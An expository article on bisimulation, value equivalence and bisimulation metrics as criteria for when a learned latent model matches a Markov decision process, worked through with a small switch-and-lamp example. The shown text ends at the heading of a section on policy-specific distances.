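# Value equivalence and bisimulation: when a learned latent model matches the true decision process

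## Decision processes, learned latent models and what a match could mean

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from rewards how to act. A model-based agent also learns to predict where each action leads and what reward it brings, so it can compare courses of action before trying them. When the input is large, such as a camera image, many systems compress it into a short learned description, called a latent state, and plan by predicting how that description changes. Bisimulation and value equivalence are the two main criteria for deciding whether such a model matches the process it represents. Bisimulation concerns rewards and transitions, while value equivalence concerns only the values that planning computes from them.

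*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way agents use models, which is to estimate the rewards and transitions from data and then plan as if the estimate were accurate. A criterion for a match is needed because errors in the model can make the plan worse. Some errors do no harm to the plan, and the criteria differ in which errors they allow.

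### States, rewards and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) for moving to state s′ afterwards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of choosing action a in state s. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same state.

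A small example process has five states. Four of them combine a switch x, which is 0 or 1, with a lamp y, which is off or on. At each step the lamp comes up on or off with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The action "switch" flips x, and the action "stay" leaves it unchanged. The reward at each step is the value of x before the agent acts. The fifth state, u, is disconnected from the others. Both actions lead from u back to u and give a reward of 0.9. The discount factor is 0.9.

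The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of all future rewards, each shrunk according to its distance in time:

V^π(s) = E( r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ), starting in s and following π.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now. Murphy (2025), in the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the discount keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and puts more weight on rewards that come soon. The discount also reflects an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step, which is one in ten when γ = 0.9.

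The action value fixes the first action and leaves the rest to the policy:

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V^π(s′).

In words, it is the reward now plus the discounted average value of wherever the action leads.

Most methods compute values by way of the Bellman operator, a one-step update that turns any guess v at the values into another guess:

(T_π v)(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · ( r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) ).

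The new guess at s is the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted old guess at the state that follows. Repeated updates converge to V^π from any starting guess. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) builds its theory on this standard fact. In the example, if the policy stays at x = 1 and switches at x = 0, and the starting guess is zero everywhere, the guesses at x = 1 run 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on towards 10. Each update removes a tenth of the remaining gap. A learned model has its own Bellman operator, which uses the learned rewards and transitions in place of the true ones.

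The optimal values V* and Q* are the highest that any policy can reach. They satisfy

V*(s) = max_a Q*(s,a), where Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V*(s′),

and an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q* acts optimally. In the example the sums are short. At x = 1 the best course is to stay and collect 1 for ever, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. At x = 0 the best course is to switch, which pays nothing now and leads to a state worth 10, so V* = 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent at x = 0 that stays for one step and then acts well gets Q* = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. At u the agent collects 0.9 for ever, and 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) is again 9. The lamp makes no difference to any of these numbers.

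| State | Reward | Q* for "stay" | Q* for "switch" | V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, lamp on or off | 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 10 |
| x = 0, lamp on or off | 0 | 8.1 | 9 | 9 |
| u | 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The states u and x = 0 both have an optimal value of 9 but otherwise have little in common. At u the agent earns 0.9 at each step whatever it does. At x = 0 it earns nothing and reaches a return of 9 only by flipping the switch. If it always stays there, its return is 0.

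### Encoding, and stepping in the latent model

A latent model has an encoder φ, which maps each state s to a latent state z = φ(s), and learned rewards r̂(z,a) and transitions p̂(z′|z,a) between latent states. An agent can then plan using only the latent model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) warns against confusing the true state, which belongs to the environment, with the latent state, which the agent constructs from its own data. The two need not correspond one to one. Learned models of this kind are now called world models. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) argues that a latent state is better when it holds what its use requires, not when it holds more information. For example, a model trained to reconstruct the camera image has to keep the lamp, because the lamp is in the picture, whereas a model trained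 only to control the switch does not need to.

To see what correct latent transitions would be, picture a square with the true state s at its top left corner. The top edge is a step of the real process under action a. The left edge is the encoder, which leads down from s to φ(s). The bottom edge is a step of the latent model under the same action, and the right edge is the encoder again, applied to the new true state. Two routes run from s to the bottom right corner: step then encode, or encode then step. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, draw this square for deterministic environments and require both routes to end at the same latent state. When transitions are random, the routes must give the same probabilities over latent states. The condition is transition consistency:

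Σ p(s′|s,a), summed over all s′ with φ(s′) = z′, equals p̂(z′|φ(s),a), for every s, a and z′.

Suppose an encoder drops the lamp and keeps the rest, so the latent states are 0, 1 and u. If the switch is at 0 with the lamp on and the agent flips the switch, the true process moves to x = 1, with the lamp on or off with equal probability. Both outcomes encode to latent state 1. Encoding the starting state first gives latent state 0, and a latent step under "switch" then leads to 1. Both orders give the same result here and from every other state.

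Agreement of this kind is cheap to obtain if nothing else constrains the encoder. Zhu's example is an encoder that sends every history to one constant, which makes the next latent state perfectly predictable and gives no help with decisions. An encoder that keeps the lamp and forgets the switch (with u as a latent state of its own) passes too, because the lamp's next state is a coin toss on either route. What both encoders lack is reward preservation, the condition that the latent state and the action determine the true expected reward:

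r(s,a) = r̂(φ(s),a), for every s and a.

The lamp encoder fails here because it maps a state with reward 1 and a state with reward 0 to the same latent state. *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) imposes both equations at once, in a slightly more general form that allows an action to have a different label in the latent model.

An agent often cannot see the true state, so the encoder instead maps the history of everything the agent has observed and done to a latent state. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, write the same two conditions with the history in place of s. For example, if a camera shows only the lamp, no single image reveals x, but an agent that knows the switch began at 0 can count its own flips. A window covering the last few steps would not be enough, because a flip made a thousand steps ago still counts. The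 exact summary of a history is the belief state, the probability of each true state given that history. Murphy notes that computing the belief state, and the best policy from it, is intractable in general, so practical systems learn a summary instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a common design, the recurrent state-space model, which carries a deterministic memory from step to step and adds a random component for whatever remains uncertain.

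### From a full copy to the right optimal values

The strictest match is a copy of the whole process. For the switch and lamp, that means five latent states, one for each true state, with the true transitions between them, including the lamp's coin tosses. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider set this standard for deterministic environments in their definition of a faithful latent world model. The definition requires transition consistency and state sufficiency, which means that distinct true states never share a latent state. They deliberately leave out rewards because a model that keeps the full state can serve any task later defined on it. If the reward moved from the switch to the lamp, the five-state copy would need only a new reward function, while a model without the lamp would be useless for the new task.

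If the reward will not change, the model can ignore the lamp. Merging each pair of states that differ only in the lamp leaves three latent states and preserves both rewards and transition consistency. The result is a copy after harmless merging. Its formal basis is bisimulation, which groups states so that, for every action, members of a group have the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group. The state u must remain separate from x = 0 because the two have different rewards and "switch" leads to x = 1 from only one of them.

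A looser standard doesn't require step-by-step agreement, only that the model give the right values for all policies, or for all policies in some chosen set. Value equivalence, which *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced, is one such standard. A model can meet it with false rewards and false transitions. For example, we can keep the three latent states but change "stay" at x = 1 so that it gives reward 1.9 and leads to u. The true process gives reward 1 and remains at x = 1, so the altered model has the wrong reward and the wrong destination. Yet a policy that stays at x = 1 has value 1.9 + 0.9 × 9 = 10 there, which is its true value. Policies that always switch at x = 1 never use the altered entry. Every deterministic policy on the three states therefore has its true value in the altered model.

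The errors cancel only for those policies. Consider a policy that tosses a coin between staying and switching at x = 1 and always switches at x = 0. Its value from x = 1 is about 6.90 in the true process and about 9.24 in the altered model. Once the set includes randomising policies, the altered model no longer gives the right values, and the only three-state model that does is the true one. Whether a model meets the criterion therefore depends substantially on the choice of policies. In larger processes, a model can often differ more from the true process and still meet the criterion. Grimm and colleagues show that if part of the state doesn't affect the value of any policy in the set, a model can have any dynamics for that part.

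The weakest of the standards requires only that the optimal values be correct. Suppose a model merges u with x = 0 into one latent state that loops on itself with reward 0.9 for either action, and leaves x = 1 unchanged, with "switch" leading to the merged state. The model's optimal values are 9 and 10, which are correct for all five true states. But both actions have the same value in the merged state, so a planner at x = 0 may choose "stay", and if it keeps doing so its return is 0 instead of 9. If the merged state instead averaged the rewards and transitions of its two members equally, the optimal values would be the same, but "stay" would have value 8.55 and "switch" 9, so the planner would choose correctly.

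Requiring the right Q* rules out the bad merger, because the model gives "stay" a value of 9 at x = 0 and the true value is 8.1. The ordering of the standards is well established. Ni and colleagues prove that an encoder that preserves rewards and the distribution of the next latent state also preserves Q*, and that the converse can fail. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, rank rules for merging states similarly. The strictest rules preserve the one-step model, followed by those that preserve Q for all policies, then Q* alone, and finally only the best action.

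Even an exact Q* may not determine the dynamics. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, illustrate this with a deterministic maze that has a single rewarded goal. The optimal value of a position is γ^d, where d is the length of the shortest path to the goal. The action values therefore show whether a move brings the agent closer to the goal, but if several positions are the same distance from it, the values do not identify which of them the move leads to.

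## Exact bisimulation and the smallest equivalent model (1989–2006)

Bisimulation comes from the theory of concurrent processes, where researchers needed to define when two programs behave alike towards anything that interacts with them. The original version, from around 1980, had no probabilities. *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing* (Larsen and Skou, 1989) extended it to processes in which an action leads to a random next state, and related it to tests that an experimenter could run.

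These processes have states, actions and transition probabilities but no rewards. An observer can notice only whether an action is available. Deng and Feng (2017), in *Probabilistic Bisimilarity as Testing Equivalence*, describe the simplest known set of tests. The empty test always succeeds. The test "do a, then t" fails if action a is unavailable, and otherwise runs test t from whichever state a leads to. A conjunction runs two tests on separate copies of the same state and succeeds if both succeed, so its success probability is the product of theirs. Two states are bisimilar exactly when every test succeeds with the same probability from both. Others first proved this result with advanced topology, and Deng and Feng give an elementary proof for finite processes.

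The conjunction is essential. Suppose that from state s, action a leads with probability 1/2 to a state where both b and c are available, and otherwise to a dead end. From state t, a leads with equal probability to a state where only b is available or to one where only c is. "Do a, then b" succeeds half the time from either state, and so does "do a, then c", so no sequence of actions separates s from t. But "do a, then try b on one copy of the resulting state and c on another" succeeds half the time from s and never from t, so the two are not bisimilar. Trace equivalence is weaker than bisimulation because it compares only the probabilities of observation sequences, given the actions. Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009), in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, found that how trace equivalence relates to bisimulation depends on how much of the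 state the agent can observe.

### Bisimulation with rewards

Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, brought the idea to planning. Planners often work with processes too large to list state by state, and many algorithms of the time repeatedly grouped similar states during planning. Dean and Givan proposed grouping them once, before planning. Their condition on transitions resembles older conditions from the theory of finite automata, and also "lumpability", the condition under which merging the states of a Markov chain yields another Markov chain.

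Givan, Dean and Greig gave the definition its standard form in 2003, and Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, restate it. A grouping of states is a bisimulation if, for any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group, every action a and every group G,

r(s₁,a) = r(s₂,a) and P(G|s₁,a) = P(G|s₂,a), where P(G|s,a) = Σ p(s′|s,a), summed over s′ in G.

The transition condition depends on how successor states are grouped, so one can only check a grouping as a whole. Putting every state in its own group always gives a bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation groups them together, and the coarsest bisimulation groups all bisimilar states together. Gelada and colleagues give the example of the Atari game Asteroids, where the asteroids' colours vary at random without affecting play, so two screens that differ only in those colours are bisimilar.

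Any bisimulation yields a smaller MDP, its quotient. The states of the quotient are the groups, the reward of a group is the reward of any member, and the probability of moving from one group to another is P(G|s,a) for any member s. Solving the quotient also solves the original process. To see why, compute optimal values by repeated updates, starting from a guess of zero everywhere. Suppose the current guess v gives all members of each group the same value v(G). The next estimate of the value of action a at s is

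r(s,a) + γ Σ_G P(G|s,a) v(G),

and every term is the same for all members of a group. The new guess is therefore constant on groups too, and so is the limit. Bisimilar states have the same Q*, and a best action for a group is a best action for each of its members.

The same argument works for any policy that acts the same way in bisimilar states, but not for other policies. In the switch-and-lamp process of the previous section, for example, a policy could always switch at x = 0, and at x = 1 stay when the lamp is on and switch when it is off. Its value at x = 1 is about 7.21 with the lamp on and 6.59 with the lamp off, although the two states are bisimilar. The average, 6.90, is the value of tossing a coin to choose between staying and switching, because the lamp serves only as the coin. Gelada and colleagues argue that a search for a good policy can leave out such policies, since they enlarge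 the search and cannot improve on the best policy that treats bisimilar states alike.

### Partition refinement

Dean and Givan's algorithm finds the coarsest bisimulation by starting with a coarse partition of the states and splitting blocks only when necessary. Two states start in the same block if they have the same reward for every action. The algorithm then compares a block C with a block B under an action a. If the states in C have different probabilities of moving into B, it splits C into the largest pieces whose states all have the same probability. It stops when no block needs splitting for any choice of B and a.

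In the example, the rewards are 1, 0 and 0.9, so the starting partition already has three blocks: the two states with x = 1, the two states with x = 0, and u. Under "stay", each state with x = 1 moves to each of the two states with x = 1 with probability 1/2, so it remains in its block with probability 1. Under "switch", it moves to the block x = 0 with probability 1. The lamp affects which member of a block comes next but not the probability of reaching the block. The block x = 0 behaves in the same way, and u is alone in its block, so nothing splits and the five states end in three blocks.

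The rewards alone were enough to separate the three groups because they happen to differ. If the reward at u were 0 instead of 0.9, the starting partition would have only two blocks, with u in the same block as the two states at x = 0. Under "switch", the x = 0 states move into the block x = 1 with probability 1, and u moves there with probability 0. The algorithm would then split u off, again giving three groups.

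Every bisimulation fits inside the blocks of the starting partition, because a bisimulation never joins states with different rewards. Each split preserves this property. Suppose it holds for the current partition, and two states p and q in block C have different probabilities of moving into block B. For any bisimulation, B is a union of some of its groups. If p and q shared a group, they would have equal probabilities of reaching each of those groups, and so of reaching B. So no bisimulation puts p and q together, and every bisimulation still fits inside the blocks after the split. When the splitting stops, the partition is itself a bisimulation and every other bisimulation fits inside it, so it is the unique coarsest one.

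The number of splits is at most the number of final blocks, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of that number. This takes little computation if the states are listed individually. It is much harder if the process is described compactly by variables, since m yes-or-no variables describe 2^m states. Dean and Givan prove that finding the coarsest grouping from such a description is NP-hard (no known method solves all such problems efficiently), even when the answer is short.

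A method that takes less computation keeps or drops whole variables, but it can miss some merges. Dean and Givan give an example with three variables, A, B and C. Reward depends only on A, B affects the future of A only while A is false, and C affects neither A nor B. The coarsest bisimulation has three groups: A true, A false with B true, and A false with B false. A method that can only drop whole variables drops C and is left with four groups. The extra group does not make the plan worse. Dean and Givan show that an algorithm that splits more than necessary, but never less, still returns a bisimulation whose solution solves the original process. They also show that several planning algorithms then in use amount to this kind of over-splitting.

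Allowing small errors makes the smallest equivalent model harder to find. Even-Dar and Mansour show in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the smallest approximately equivalent MDP is NP-hard even when the states are listed explicitly.

### Merging more than bisimulation allows

An agent that only needs to act well may be able to merge more states. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, arranged existing merging rules into the five levels in the table below. The strictest is bisimulation, which the 2022 survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* also calls "model-irrelevance abstraction". Walsh and colleagues summarise what each level guarantees for planning in the merged model and for Q-learning, which estimates action values from experience without a model.

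| Merged states share | Planning in the merged model | Q-learning on merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions between groups (bisimulation) | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Q for every policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Q* | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | May not converge unless the agent explores with a fixed policy, but the learned values still pick optimal actions |
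| The best action only | Can be suboptimal | Can converge to a suboptimal policy |

Each level merges at least as much as the one above it. For example, bisimulation can separate states that have equal Q-values under every policy. Suppose three states loop on themselves forever, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 per step. A fourth state always moves to the 0.5 loop, and a fifth moves to the 0 loop or the 1 loop with equal probability. The fourth and fifth states both give a reward of 0 on the first step. With a discount factor of 0.9, both are worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 under every policy, so a rule that compares only Q-values merges them. Bisimulation keeps them apart because their next states fall in different groups.

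The states u and x = 0 have different Q* values for "stay", so a rule that keeps Q* separates them. But "switch" is optimal in both states, with value 9, so a coarser rule that keeps only the best action and its value may merge them. The planner still chooses correctly if the merged state is a weighted average of the two, however small the weight on x = 0.

Merging states that share only their best action can mislead the planner about how to reach them, because their values can differ. "Stay" is optimal at both x = 1 and u, so this rule may merge them, although x = 1 is worth 10 and u is worth 9. Suppose another state has one action that leads to u with a reward of 0.1 and another that leads to x = 1 with no reward. The true values of these actions are 8.2 and 9. If the model averages the two merged states equally, the merged state is worth 9.5, so the actions appear to be worth 8.65 and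 8.55, and the planner goes to u.

Walsh and colleagues use a grid world to show how much each rule reduces the number of states. A state has a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter, and the last two can each take d values. The penalty for changing the colour depends on the current colour, so Q* does too, although changing it is never optimal. The number of states grows with d² if nothing is merged, with d under the rule that keeps Q*, and not with d under the rule that keeps the best action and its value. The rule that keeps only the best action gives the smallest state, X alone, but planning with it produces a suboptimal policy.

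Grouping rules that depend on optimal values usually require solving the process first, whereas bisimulation requires only the rewards and transitions. Solving the process first defeats the purpose if the grouping was meant to make it easier to solve. Walsh and colleagues accept the extra work because they solve a sample of processes once and reuse the grouping in related ones, but their guarantees assume that the sample is large.

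### Merging states whose actions have different names

Bisimulation compares states action by action, so it can also miss a similarity that depends on renaming the actions. Suppose the agent in the example has two buttons, left and right. When the lamp is on, left flips the switch and right leaves it alone. When the lamp is off, right flips the switch and left leaves it alone. The two states with x = 1 are no longer bisimilar, because pressing left leads to x = 0 when the lamp is on and to x = 1 when it is off. The coarsest bisimulation now puts each of the five states in its own class, even though the process differs from the original only in its button labels.

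Ravindran and Barto dealt with this by defining MDP homomorphisms, which Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, built into a minimisation theory modelled on the one for finite automata. A homomorphism consists of an encoder φ and, for each state s, a map α_s from true actions to latent actions, with

r(s,a) = r̂(φ(s), α_s(a)), and

Σ p(s′|s,a), summed over all s′ with φ(s′) = z′, equals p̂(z′|φ(s), α_s(a)).

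For the two buttons, α_s translates left to "switch" when the lamp is on and to "stay" when it is off. The three-state model then works again. An agent can turn an optimal policy for the small model into one for the original process by choosing, in each state, an action that α_s translates to the best latent action. The agent has to observe the lamp, which now determines which button to press.

Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, distinguishes invariances, which are distinctions that do not matter, from equivariances, where the same behaviour has different labels in different contexts. Merging states can remove only invariances, but Rosas argues that equivariances are very common. In walking, for example, "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left is planted, and the left leg when the right is planted.

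### The model with no redundancy

If every action keeps its label, the two homomorphism equations become the previous section's conditions on a latent model, reward preservation and transition consistency. These conditions and a third that rules out redundancy determine the latent model completely.

Let φ be an encoder from a finite set of states onto a set of latent states, so that every latent state is the code of at least one true state. (Under transition consistency, a rollout that begins from a code never reaches a latent state that isn't a code, because all the probability goes to codes.) Assume that reward preservation and transition consistency hold for every state and action, and group together the true states with the same code.

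This grouping is a bisimulation because it meets both conditions in the definition. If s₁ and s₂ both have code z, then r(s₁,a) and r(s₂,a) both equal r̂(z,a), and their probabilities of moving to the group with code z′ both equal p̂(z′|z,a). Conversely, the quotient by any bisimulation is a latent model that satisfies both equations. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, prove the same correspondence for a broader class of processes that produce outcomes in response to actions. They show that a map between models preserves behaviour in this step-by-step sense if and only if the grouping it induces is a bisimulation.

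If we also assume that no two distinct latent states are bisimilar in the latent model, then the grouping is the coarsest bisimulation. To prove this, we must show that any two bisimilar true states, s₁ and s₂, have the same code.

Every bisimulation fits inside the coarsest one, so all true states with a given code lie in the same group of the coarsest bisimulation. Each latent state therefore belongs to exactly one of those groups. Use them to group the latent states, putting z₁ and z₂ together if their true states lie in the same coarsest group G. This grouping of latent states is a bisimulation of the latent model. For rewards, let s₁ have code z₁ and s₂ have code z₂. Then

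r̂(z₁,a) = r(s₁,a) = r(s₂,a) = r̂(z₂,a),

where the middle equality holds because s₁ and s₂ are bisimilar. For transitions, the latent probability of moving from z₁ into the latent states that belong to a group G′ is, by transition consistency, the true probability P(G′|s₁,a). This equals P(G′|s₂,a), which is the latent probability of moving there from z₂. So z₁ and z₂ are bisimilar in the latent model. Since the model has no redundancy, they are the same latent state, and s₁ and s₂ have the same code.

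Any two such models of the same process are therefore identical up to the names of their latent states. Their encoders φ₁ and φ₂ both group the true states by the coarsest bisimulation, so pairing φ₁(s) with φ₂(s) matches the latent states one to one. Matched latent states have the same rewards, because both equal r(s,a), and the same transition probabilities, because both equal the true probabilities of moving between the groups. In the example, every model that satisfies the three conditions has three latent states and the same table of rewards and transitions.

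Under the theorem, the latent model is a copy of the original process only if no two states of the original are bisimilar. In that case each group of the coarsest bisimulation contains one state, so the encoder is one-to-one and the model is the original with its states renamed. If two states are bisimilar, the encoder merges them and state sufficiency fails. Recovering the full state, for example to use the model for a task with a different reward, therefore requires either a process without bisimilar pairs or dropping the condition against redundancy.

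### Dropping the conditions one at a time

Reward preservation stops the encoder from discarding too much. The constant encoder of the previous section, which here maps all five states to one latent state, satisfies transition consistency and has no redundancy, since it has only one latent state. But that state can have only one reward per action, and the true rewards are 1, 0 and 0.9. If the model uses a reward c for both actions, it gives every state the value 10c and rates "stay" and "switch" equally everywhere, so it isn't useful for any c. This failure, known as collapse, is a practical danger in trained encoders, especially when rewards are rare.

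Without transition consistency, a model can have every reward right and still give the wrong plan. For example, suppose the encoder drops the lamp and the latent states 0, 1 and u have the correct rewards, but "switch" does nothing in the latent model. The three rewards differ, so there is no redundancy. At x = 0 the model predicts zero reward forever, whichever action the agent takes, so its V* there is 0 instead of 9. The actions therefore tie, and an agent that breaks the tie in favour of "stay" never earns anything. A test that encoded true states and checked only the predicted reward of the next action would miss the error, because the model's predictions are wrong only two or more steps ahead.

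If we remove only the condition against redundancy, the plan stays correct but the model's size is no longer fixed. The encoder that keeps all five states separate satisfies both reward preservation and transition consistency, and so does the encoder that drops the lamp. Two encoders with four latent states also satisfy both, one distinguishing lamp on from lamp off only at x = 1 and the other only at x = 0. They are valid because the lamp is set by a fresh coin toss at every step, so its current setting affects nothing later. All four models give the correct optimal values, with between three and five latent states. A model can therefore get rewards and transitions exactly right and still keep a distractor.

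### Generators smaller than any merged model

In the theorem, "smallest" means the smallest model that assigns each state to a single latent state. Sometimes an even smaller model produces exactly the same outcomes. Rosas and colleagues study such cases for processes with hidden states, where only the probability of each sequence of outcomes given the actions matters.

Merging bisimilar states does not always give the smallest model with the same outcome probabilities. For example, suppose a process has three states and actions make no difference. The state "heads" produces 1 forever, and "tails" produces 0 forever. The process starts in "toss", which produces 1 or 0 with equal probability, then moves to heads after a 1 or tails after a 0. No two states are bisimilar, because their next outcomes have different probabilities, so none can be merged. But a two-state model without toss, starting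 in heads or tails with equal probability, also produces all 1s half the time and all 0s half the time.

This is because toss behaves as a mixture of the other two states. The probability of any sequence of outcomes from toss is the average of its probabilities from heads and from tails. Rosas and colleagues measure this redundancy by listing, for each sequence of actions and outcomes, the probability of those outcomes from every starting state. The sequence 1, 1 gives the list (1, 0, 1/2) for heads, tails and toss, the sequence 0, 0 gives (0, 1, 1/2), and the sequence 0, 1 gives (0, 0, 0). The "canonical dimension" is the number of linearly independent lists, here 2. If it equals the number of states, no model with fewer states produces the same behaviour. Merging bisimilar states combines only states with identical entries in every list, so the coarsest bisimulation can still have more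 states than the canonical dimension.

A smaller model may be hard to find or may not exist. Rosas and colleagues know of no general method for constructing the smallest model, and for some processes no ordinary model has as few states as the canonical dimension. If "probabilities" may be negative, any model with more states than this dimension can be made smaller, but one can no longer sample a sequence of states from it. Loosening the rule for merging states is not a solution either, because it changes the behaviour.

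Rosas and colleagues prove that when a model's state depends only on past actions and outcomes, merging all bisimilar states does give the smallest model of that kind, again unique up to renaming. This covers an agent that builds its latent state from its own history. The smallest model's states are groups of histories that lead to the same predictions about the future. In the coin example there are three such groups: no outcome yet, a first outcome of 1, and a first outcome of 0. The two-state generator is smaller only because its starting state already fixes the result of the toss, which no agent could know before the first outcome.

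## Distances between states and bounds on value error (2004–2023)

Exact bisimulation requires identical rewards and identical probabilities, so a tiny numerical difference can prevent two states from being merged. Suppose the switch in the switch-and-lamp example sticks slightly when the lamp is on, so that at x = 0 "switch" succeeds with probability 0.999 instead of 1. The two states at x = 0 now have different probabilities of reaching x = 1, and the coarsest bisimulation has four groups instead of three. Yet the optimal values of the two states differ by less than 0.001. Probabilities estimated from data almost never match exactly, so an agent that applied the definition to its estimates would merge very few states.

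In 2004 Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance, adapting earlier work in formal verification, the field that proves properties of programs and systems. Their distance is zero for bisimilar states and grows smoothly as rewards and probabilities move apart:

d(s,t) = max_a ( |r(s,a) − r(t,a)| + γ W_d( p(·|s,a), p(·|t,a) ) ).

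For each action, the formula adds the gap between the two immediate rewards to the discounted distance between the two next-state distributions. The distance between the states is the largest of these totals. Ferns and colleagues multiply the reward term by a constant, usually 1 − γ, which keeps every distance below 1. The version above omits the constant, as later work often does, so that distances are in the same units as values.

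### Wasserstein distance

The term W_d is the Wasserstein distance, also called the Kantorovich distance. It measures the cheapest way to turn one probability distribution into another by moving probability between states, when moving one unit from s to t costs d(s,t):

W_d(P,Q) = the minimum of Σ l(s,t) d(s,t), over all plans l.

A plan l specifies how much probability, l(s,t), to move from s to t. The amounts leaving each s must add up to P(s), and those arriving at each t to Q(t). With the sticking switch, "switch" leads to x = 1 with probability 0.999 when the lamp is on and with probability 1 when it is off. The best plan leaves 0.999 at x = 1 and moves 0.001 from x = 0 to x = 1, so the distance between the two distributions is 0.001 times the distance between x = 0 and x = 1.

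Total variation, a simpler measure, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Here it would be 0.001 however much x = 0 and x = 1 differed. The Wasserstein distance also depends on how much they differ, because it weights the probability moved by the distance between the states.

The Wasserstein distance between P and Q can also be defined using functions v on states that never differ between two states by more than their distance, so that v(s) − v(t) ≤ d(s,t) for every pair. It is the largest difference between the average of v under P and its average under Q that any such function can produce. A value function can serve as v, which is how the distance bounds values.

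### Why the distance exists, and what it bounds

The definition is circular, since d appears on both sides. Ferns and colleagues solve it the way planners compute values, by starting from zero everywhere and updating repeatedly. The first update gives the largest reward gap between two states for any action, and later updates add gaps further ahead. The distances never fall from one update to the next, and if rewards lie between 0 and 1 they cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). They therefore converge, and Ferns and colleagues prove that the limit satisfies the equation. The solution is unique because each update multiplies the largest disagreement between any two candidate distances by at most γ, so it cannot leave two different candidates unchanged.

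Two states are at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar. If the distance is zero, then for every action the rewards match and the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions is zero. Both states therefore have the same probability of reaching each group of states at distance zero from one another, which is the transition condition for a bisimulation. Conversely, if two states are bisimilar, every update leaves their distance at zero.

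The main theorem bounds differences in optimal value:

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s,t).

The proof runs the updates for values and distances side by side, both starting from zero. Suppose that after n updates the values of any two states differ by at most the distance between them. The current values are then one of the functions v in the second description, so their averages over next states differ by at most the Wasserstein distance. The next distance is the largest sum, over actions, of the reward gap and this Wasserstein distance, so the values after n + 1 updates obey the same bound. The bound therefore also holds in the limit.

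In the original example, with a switch that never sticks, the reward gap between x = 0 and x = 1 is 1. Taking "stay" in both states leaves the pair unchanged, and taking "switch" in both swaps them. Either way d = 1 + 0.9d, so d = 10. Between x = 0 and u, "stay" gives the largest discounted total, with a reward gap of 0.9 at every step, so the distance is 9. The table compares these distances with the differences in optimal value. Its last column gives the distances for the optimal policy alone, which the next part explains.

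| Pair of states | Difference in V* | Distance d | Distance under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 and x = 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| x = 0 and u | 0 | 9 | 1.8 |
| x = 1 and u | 1 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Same x, lamp on and lamp off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The theorem holds for every pair, but the distances are much larger than the differences they bound because they take a maximum over actions. The distance of 10 is the difference in value between x = 1 and x = 0 if the agent stays forever in each, although staying at x = 0 is not optimal. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, calls this pessimism and gives an example in which two states have equal optimal values but an arbitrarily large distance. The best action is a in one state and b in the other, so comparing a with a and b with b always finds a large gap. Distances that allow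 actions to be relabelled, as MDP homomorphisms do, remove that particular gap.

Castro also cites a proof by Ferns and Precup that explains the size of the numbers. The proof shows that the distance is an optimal value in a process that runs two copies of the original side by side. A single controller picks one action for both copies and receives the gap between their rewards as its own reward, so it chooses the actions that make the two states look most different.

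To merge states using the distance, an algorithm picks some seed states, puts every state within a tolerance ε of a seed into that seed's cluster, and averages rewards and transitions over each cluster. In the units used here, Ferns and colleagues prove that the optimal value of a cluster differs from that of any member by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With the sticking switch, the two states at x = 0 are 0.9 × 0.001 × 10 = 0.009 apart. Merging them therefore gives an error bound of 0.18, while the actual error is about 0.0005.

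Ferns and colleagues tested distances between states on a grid of 25 cells with five actions. As they raised the tolerance, the Wasserstein version merged cells gradually. At a discount factor of 0.9, a version based on total variation went abruptly from merging no cells to merging all of them. The total variation version was also between 100 and 10,000 times faster to compute. The bounds on value error had much the same shape as the true error but became looser as the discount factor rose.

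Computing the distance exactly is slow because each update solves one transport problem for every pair of states and every action, and the total work grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of states. In 2005, *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, by the same three researchers, extended the definition to infinite and continuous state spaces, which occur in problems such as robot control. There was still no practical method for large problems.

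### A distance for one policy

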